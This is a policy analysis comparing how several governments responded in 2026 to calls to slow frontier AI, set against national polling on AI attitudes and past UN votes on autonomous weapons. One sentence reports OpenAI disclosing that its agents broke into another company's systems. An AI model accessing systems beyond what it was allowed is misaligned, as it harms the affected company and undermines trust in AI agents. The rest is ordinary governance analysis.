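India, Britain and Canada have responded to the 2026 calls to slow down frontier AI, but none has asked for a pause or a cap. Britain and Canada want international testing and oversight of the most capable models. India says it has no reason to pause its own research. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa joined group statements that mostly ask for access to AI.

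Britain and Canada have gone furthest, and their people are among the least enthusiastic about AI. Their governments may be following public opinion, but several other explanations fit equally well.

### India's answer

On 21 September 2026, about a week after Amodei's essay, a reporter asked sources in India's IT ministry whether the country was considering slowing down AI. Press Trust of India's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) reports that the sources replied that India was "not at the frontier end of it" and so had no reason to pause any of its research. They added, "The issue is coming up with frontier models."

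India refused to pause its own work, although the calls for a slowdown were mostly about frontier models built elsewhere. It did not say in its answer whether it would support a limit on American and Chinese companies, but its remark about frontier models suggests, if anything, that it might be sympathetic to one.

The sources said this was because Indian developers mostly build applications for Indian needs. The sources did not mention public opinion. Indian enthusiasm for AI may have made the answer easier to give, but a government with a frightened public could have given it too.

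Ravi Venkatesan, who founded an Indian policy institute, adds an economic reason in CNA's *Neither feasible nor desirable*. He argues that for most Indian workers the danger is that AI will spread too slowly. If India restrained itself, he says, foreign firms would still sell AI to Indian customers, and only Indian firms and workers would lose. This is a good argument against India slowing down alone, but it doesn't apply to a treaty that mainly binds foreign developers.

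India does build some models of its own. Kumari reports in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* that the government is supporting 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 of them large language models. By July it had allocated 9.3 million hours of computing on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. Meta reported using about 31 million such hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 alone in 2024. A cap near today's frontier would therefore hardly affect India's current projects, but its ministers will care much more about where the limit is if India later tries to catch up.

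India's government is open to some rules on AI. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said in September that regulation plays a role in every new technology, and his ministry is tightening its requirements for reporting AI incidents.

At least one Indian commentator wants the government to go further. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, Mithun MK (2026) proposes that governments agree on capability levels that would trigger extra tests or a temporary halt. He thinks India could argue that countries without frontier laboratories deserve a say before they absorb the disruption. He insists that a pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to keep their lead.

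### Statements by groups of countries

India hosted the first large AI meeting of the year, the AI Impact Summit, in February. Its declaration starts from the principle that AI's promise is best realized when all of humanity shares its benefits (AI Impact Summit, 2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary principles on development, access, trust and international cooperation. One aim is to enable all countries "to develop, adopt and deploy AI" (quoted in Business Today, *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration*, 2026).

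Business Today reported that 86 countries had endorsed the declaration, and a few days later Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the European Union. Because so many governments signed it and it imposes no obligations, the declaration provides almost no evidence of whether governments with worried publics behave differently from the rest.

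The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that includes India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, made a joint statement there with China. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for training, finance, technology transfer and fair access to data and digital infrastructure. The statement also endorsed safety, transparency and human oversight, as long as poorer countries get help to put them into practice. It did not mention a pause or a cap.

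The South Centre used almost the same phrase about development and warned that countries without their own AI capabilities could come to depend on foreign systems, including ones trained on their own national data. The meeting's official summary has a similar emphasis. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended and that recurring themes included closing gaps in access to AI and protecting human rights and children. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

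The group's silence on limits doesn't show that it opposes them, because the Geneva meeting took place three weeks before employees of the frontier companies published their letter and two months before Amodei's essay. The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, met in New Delhi in September, just as the company heads were calling for a slower pace. MK complains that their declaration recognized AI's risks but offered no restraint on frontier development. But diplomats usually negotiate such texts over weeks, so the leaders had little chance to respond to those calls.

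In Pew's survey, Brazilians are much more concerned about AI than Indonesians, yet both governments supported the same joint statement in Geneva. Either public attitudes did not affect the governments' positions, or the compromises needed to agree on a shared text hid any effect.

Even at the Security Council's session on AI on 23 September, the two frontier companies' chief executives did not propose a cap for governments to accept or reject. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and a system for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI's Sam Altman made an even vaguer call for international cooperation and decisions by accountable governments, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

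More governments may be worried than have published a position. The Journal's *We will slow down as much as necessary* quotes the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, as saying that "quite a number of states are now quite concerned".

### Britain

Britain's tone has changed a great deal. In September 2025 David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the Security Council that resilience was the only way forward. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, he meant learning to use AI tools and embedding them safely in society.

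At the UN Security Council's September 2026 session, the UK foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, put the testing of frontier models first, transparency second and resilience third. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records him arguing that governments cannot leave the protection of their people to private companies.

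On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI able to build its own successors was bringing the world to a dangerous tipping point. He wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives its four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
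- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these sets a limit on capability or computing power, but the first could lead to one. If a developer could not show that people could step in, a government that took the guardrail seriously would have to stop the work, or at least the release. The published summary does not explain who would decide this or what would happen to a company that refused.

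Britain has funded AI oversight but has been slow to legislate. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the annual budget of its AI Security Institute at about eight times that of the American counterpart. The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models. In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece that favors an international ban on superintelligence, criticized the government for still not having introduced a bill and attributed the delay to "competing priorities". The bill that Burnham promised to pass in November 2026 concerns the cyber defenses of essential services.

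Around the time of that complaint, YouGov found that 78% of Britons preferred effective regulation even if it slowed AI down. That majority had not been enough to produce a law, as one would expect if few of those people based their vote on the issue.

### Canada

In CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026), Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney calls for a global "technology stability" body, and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, calls the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". Asked whether AI threatens human existence, Solomon said only that the government takes all the risks seriously.

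Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (22 September) reports that the board would evaluate AI models before their release. Carney's template for it is the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. A body with only those powers could advise against releasing a model but could not impose a cap.

Canada has also paid for research. It gave its AI Safety Institute $50 million under its national AI strategy, and in September Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to build a safer kind of AI.

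Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's request that the US government relax antitrust law so that companies could cooperate on safety. He warned against letting a few Silicon Valley companies set the standards and "pull up the ladder behind them". A developer in a country behind the frontier can therefore have reasons to resist limits, especially those written by larger rivals.

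### Positions beside attitudes

The table compares each position with the share of people who leaned towards excitement about AI in Google's 2025 survey. Indonesia was not in that survey, so its figure is the share who told Ipsos in 2026 that AI products excite them.

| Country | Excited (%) | Position in 2026 | Main reason officials gave | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | 76 | Joint call for access, finance and capacity | Development | Group of 77 |
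| India | 69 | No pause in its own research | Not at the frontier | Press Trust of India |
| South Africa | 65 | Joint call for access, finance and capacity | Development | Group of 77 |
| Brazil | 61 | Joint call for access, finance and capacity | Development | Group of 77 |
| Britain | 45 | Guardrails and independent checks | Loss of human control | 10 Downing Street |
| Canada | About 33 | International board to test models | Models slipping out of control | Narcity |

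Britain and Canada have the two least enthusiastic publics, and their governments have asked for the most oversight. But both countries are also rich, and each has a public institute that studies AI safety. Public opinion, wealth or the institutes could explain the governments' positions, and six cases, three of which share one statement, are far too few to tell which does. Governments worried about AI probably also make more speeches about it, which makes them easier to find.

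South Korea would be a better test, because it is rich but its people are among the most positive about AI. According to the United Nations, President Lee Jae Myung addressed the Security Council on AI in September 2025, when South Korea held the council's presidency. He spoke a year before the calls to slow down, so the speech is weak evidence of how his government would respond to a limit.

India's public is one of the most enthusiastic about AI in the world, but its government has not publicly opposed limits on frontier developers. Public enthusiasm therefore does not always lead a government to oppose such limits.

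Britain and Canada are evidence against the opposite claim, that governments act as soon as enough people are worried. Public First, polling for Politico, asked people in six rich countries whether companies should pause further AI development to reduce the risks, because AI was already good enough, or continue for the sake of significant benefits. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that Public First interviewed over 2,000 people in each country from 13 to 15 September 2026. Between 45% and 51% chose a pause, and 31% to 40% chose to continue.

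Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* gives figures ranging from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. The other countries were Canada, France, Spain and the United States. In several of them, most people also accepted that their country might fall behind in AI if that made its approach safer and more responsible.

This question is harder to agree with than one about a pause "until it is proven safe", because it names what people would give up. But the interviews began within days of Amodei's essay, when the news was full of warnings, and support may fall as the alarm fades. Still, about half of Britons and Canadians told a pollster they wanted more than their governments have asked for, so fear of losing votes is unlikely to explain the two governments' caution. They may be more worried about Washington, since President Trump told the UN on 22 September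 that he rejects any global scheme to control AI.

At about the same time, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen joined the calls for a pause, according to Digi24. IRTAFAX instead describes a more cautious EU approach, involving talks with the leading laboratories and international work on evaluating models. That approach is closer to what Britain and Canada have proposed. Digi24 adds that the EU had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in AI, which made the warnings awkward for its leaders.

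The governments of the two countries that build most frontier AI have taken positions that match public opinion poorly. At the Security Council, the United States opposed a global regulator, although Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. China, whose people are among the most enthusiastic, called for stronger regulatory frameworks.

### Has public pressure changed a position?

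Burnham comes closest to suggesting that it has. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he called it "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since he took office in July. He may well be thinking about the next election.

But other events in those months could each have changed the government's position without any influence from voters. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, and the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace. Britain's own AI Security Institute warned Burnham that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, and a cyberattack that he believed had used AI disrupted the pensions ministry. Britain also had a new prime minister. Most of these events would have alarmed the public too, so opinion and policy may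 have moved together because of the same events.

The timing also gives reason to doubt that steady nervousness was enough to cause the change. Most Britons were already nervous about AI in spring 2026, and the 2025 Security Council speech had come after years of similar polls, so the change should have come earlier. A sudden rise in how important people considered the issue would fit the timing better, but the incidents would too.

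In Canada, Solomon said of models slipping out of control that "the public is concerned about that, as are we". This is the clearest mention of public opinion by any of these officials, but he did not present the public's concern as the reason for the government's. Ministers' warnings can also create the public concern they cite.

Data centers provide better evidence that public pressure affects policy. Canada announced principles for building them after a growing backlash across the country, according to *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (Karadeglija, 2026). The timing suggests that the backlash influenced the government. But the principles are voluntary and concern buildings that people live near, so they are weak evidence that similar pressure would produce a limit on training frontier models.

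Records of what ministers were reading before they changed their position would help show whether voters moved the British government. Public opinion would look much more important if ministers were studying private polls in August, before the company heads spoke, and less important if they were mostly reading briefings from the AI Security Institute.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, are the closest comparison with both polls and votes. Campaigners have sought a treaty against them for more than a decade.

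At the end of 2020 Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. On average 62% opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war, 21% supported it and the rest were unsure. India was the clearest exception, with more people in favor than against. Turks and Mexicans were among the most opposed, although Mexicans are also among the most enthusiastic about AI in general. So people in at least one emerging economy can like AI and still want to forbid a particular use of it.

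The large majorities in UN votes on autonomous weapons are not clear evidence of support for a ban, because the first resolution, in 2023, called for much less. It stressed the urgent need to address the concerns these weapons raise and requested a report from the Secretary-General on states' views. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved it by 164 votes to 5. India voted against it, as did Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger.

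In 2024 the committee approved a second resolution by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The resolution mandated talks in New York open to all states. In 2025 there were 156 votes in favor, according to Stop Killer Robots.

Small changes in these totals mean little. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that votes in favor in the full Assembly rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024. But five of the 166 came from countries, such as Botswana and Grenada, whose votes in favor were missing from the committee's count a month earlier. Support in the committee fell slightly each year.

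India's 2023 vote matched its public's unusual view, but its diplomats have usually objected on other grounds, arguing that the subject belongs in the long-running expert talks in Geneva and that a treaty would be premature. India's explanation of its 2025 vote on a separate resolution, about military AI in general, is equally legal in tone. *India’s Explanations of Vote* (2025), from the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, records that India voted in favor but abstained on two paragraphs, and that it does not accept obligations from human rights law in armed conflict. India's tense borders with two nuclear-armed neighbors could make both its people and its government reluctant to give up a weapon, without either having influenced the other.

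India's vote has also changed faster than its public opinion probably has. India was not among the three opponents in 2024 (Russia, Belarus and North Korea).

Elsewhere, governments have not followed public opinion. Most Russians opposed these weapons in the Ipsos poll, but Russia voted against the resolution. Turkey abstained in 2023, although its public was among the most opposed in the survey. Turkey makes and exports military drones, so its government had interests that most Turks do not share.

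Ordinary people would probably find a ban on autonomous weapons easier to support than a cap on frontier AI. They don't use these weapons in daily life or at work, so a ban takes nothing away from them and doesn't threaten the growth they hope for. The harm is also easy to picture, and many people think it wrong in itself for a machine to decide whom to kill. A cap would restrict a general technology because of dangers that most people have not seen, so support for it would probably be lower than the 62% in the Ipsos poll.

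A weapons ban is in some ways harder for governments than a cap on computing power. It affects national defense, and an inspector cannot easily tell whether a drone's software leaves the decision to a person. A cap would apply to large data centers, which are difficult to hide, and most countries have none big enough to be affected.

According to the campaign Stop Killer Robots, the UN Secretary-General called in October 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026. States met again in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and the campaign titled its news item on the talks "Nothing less than negotiations".
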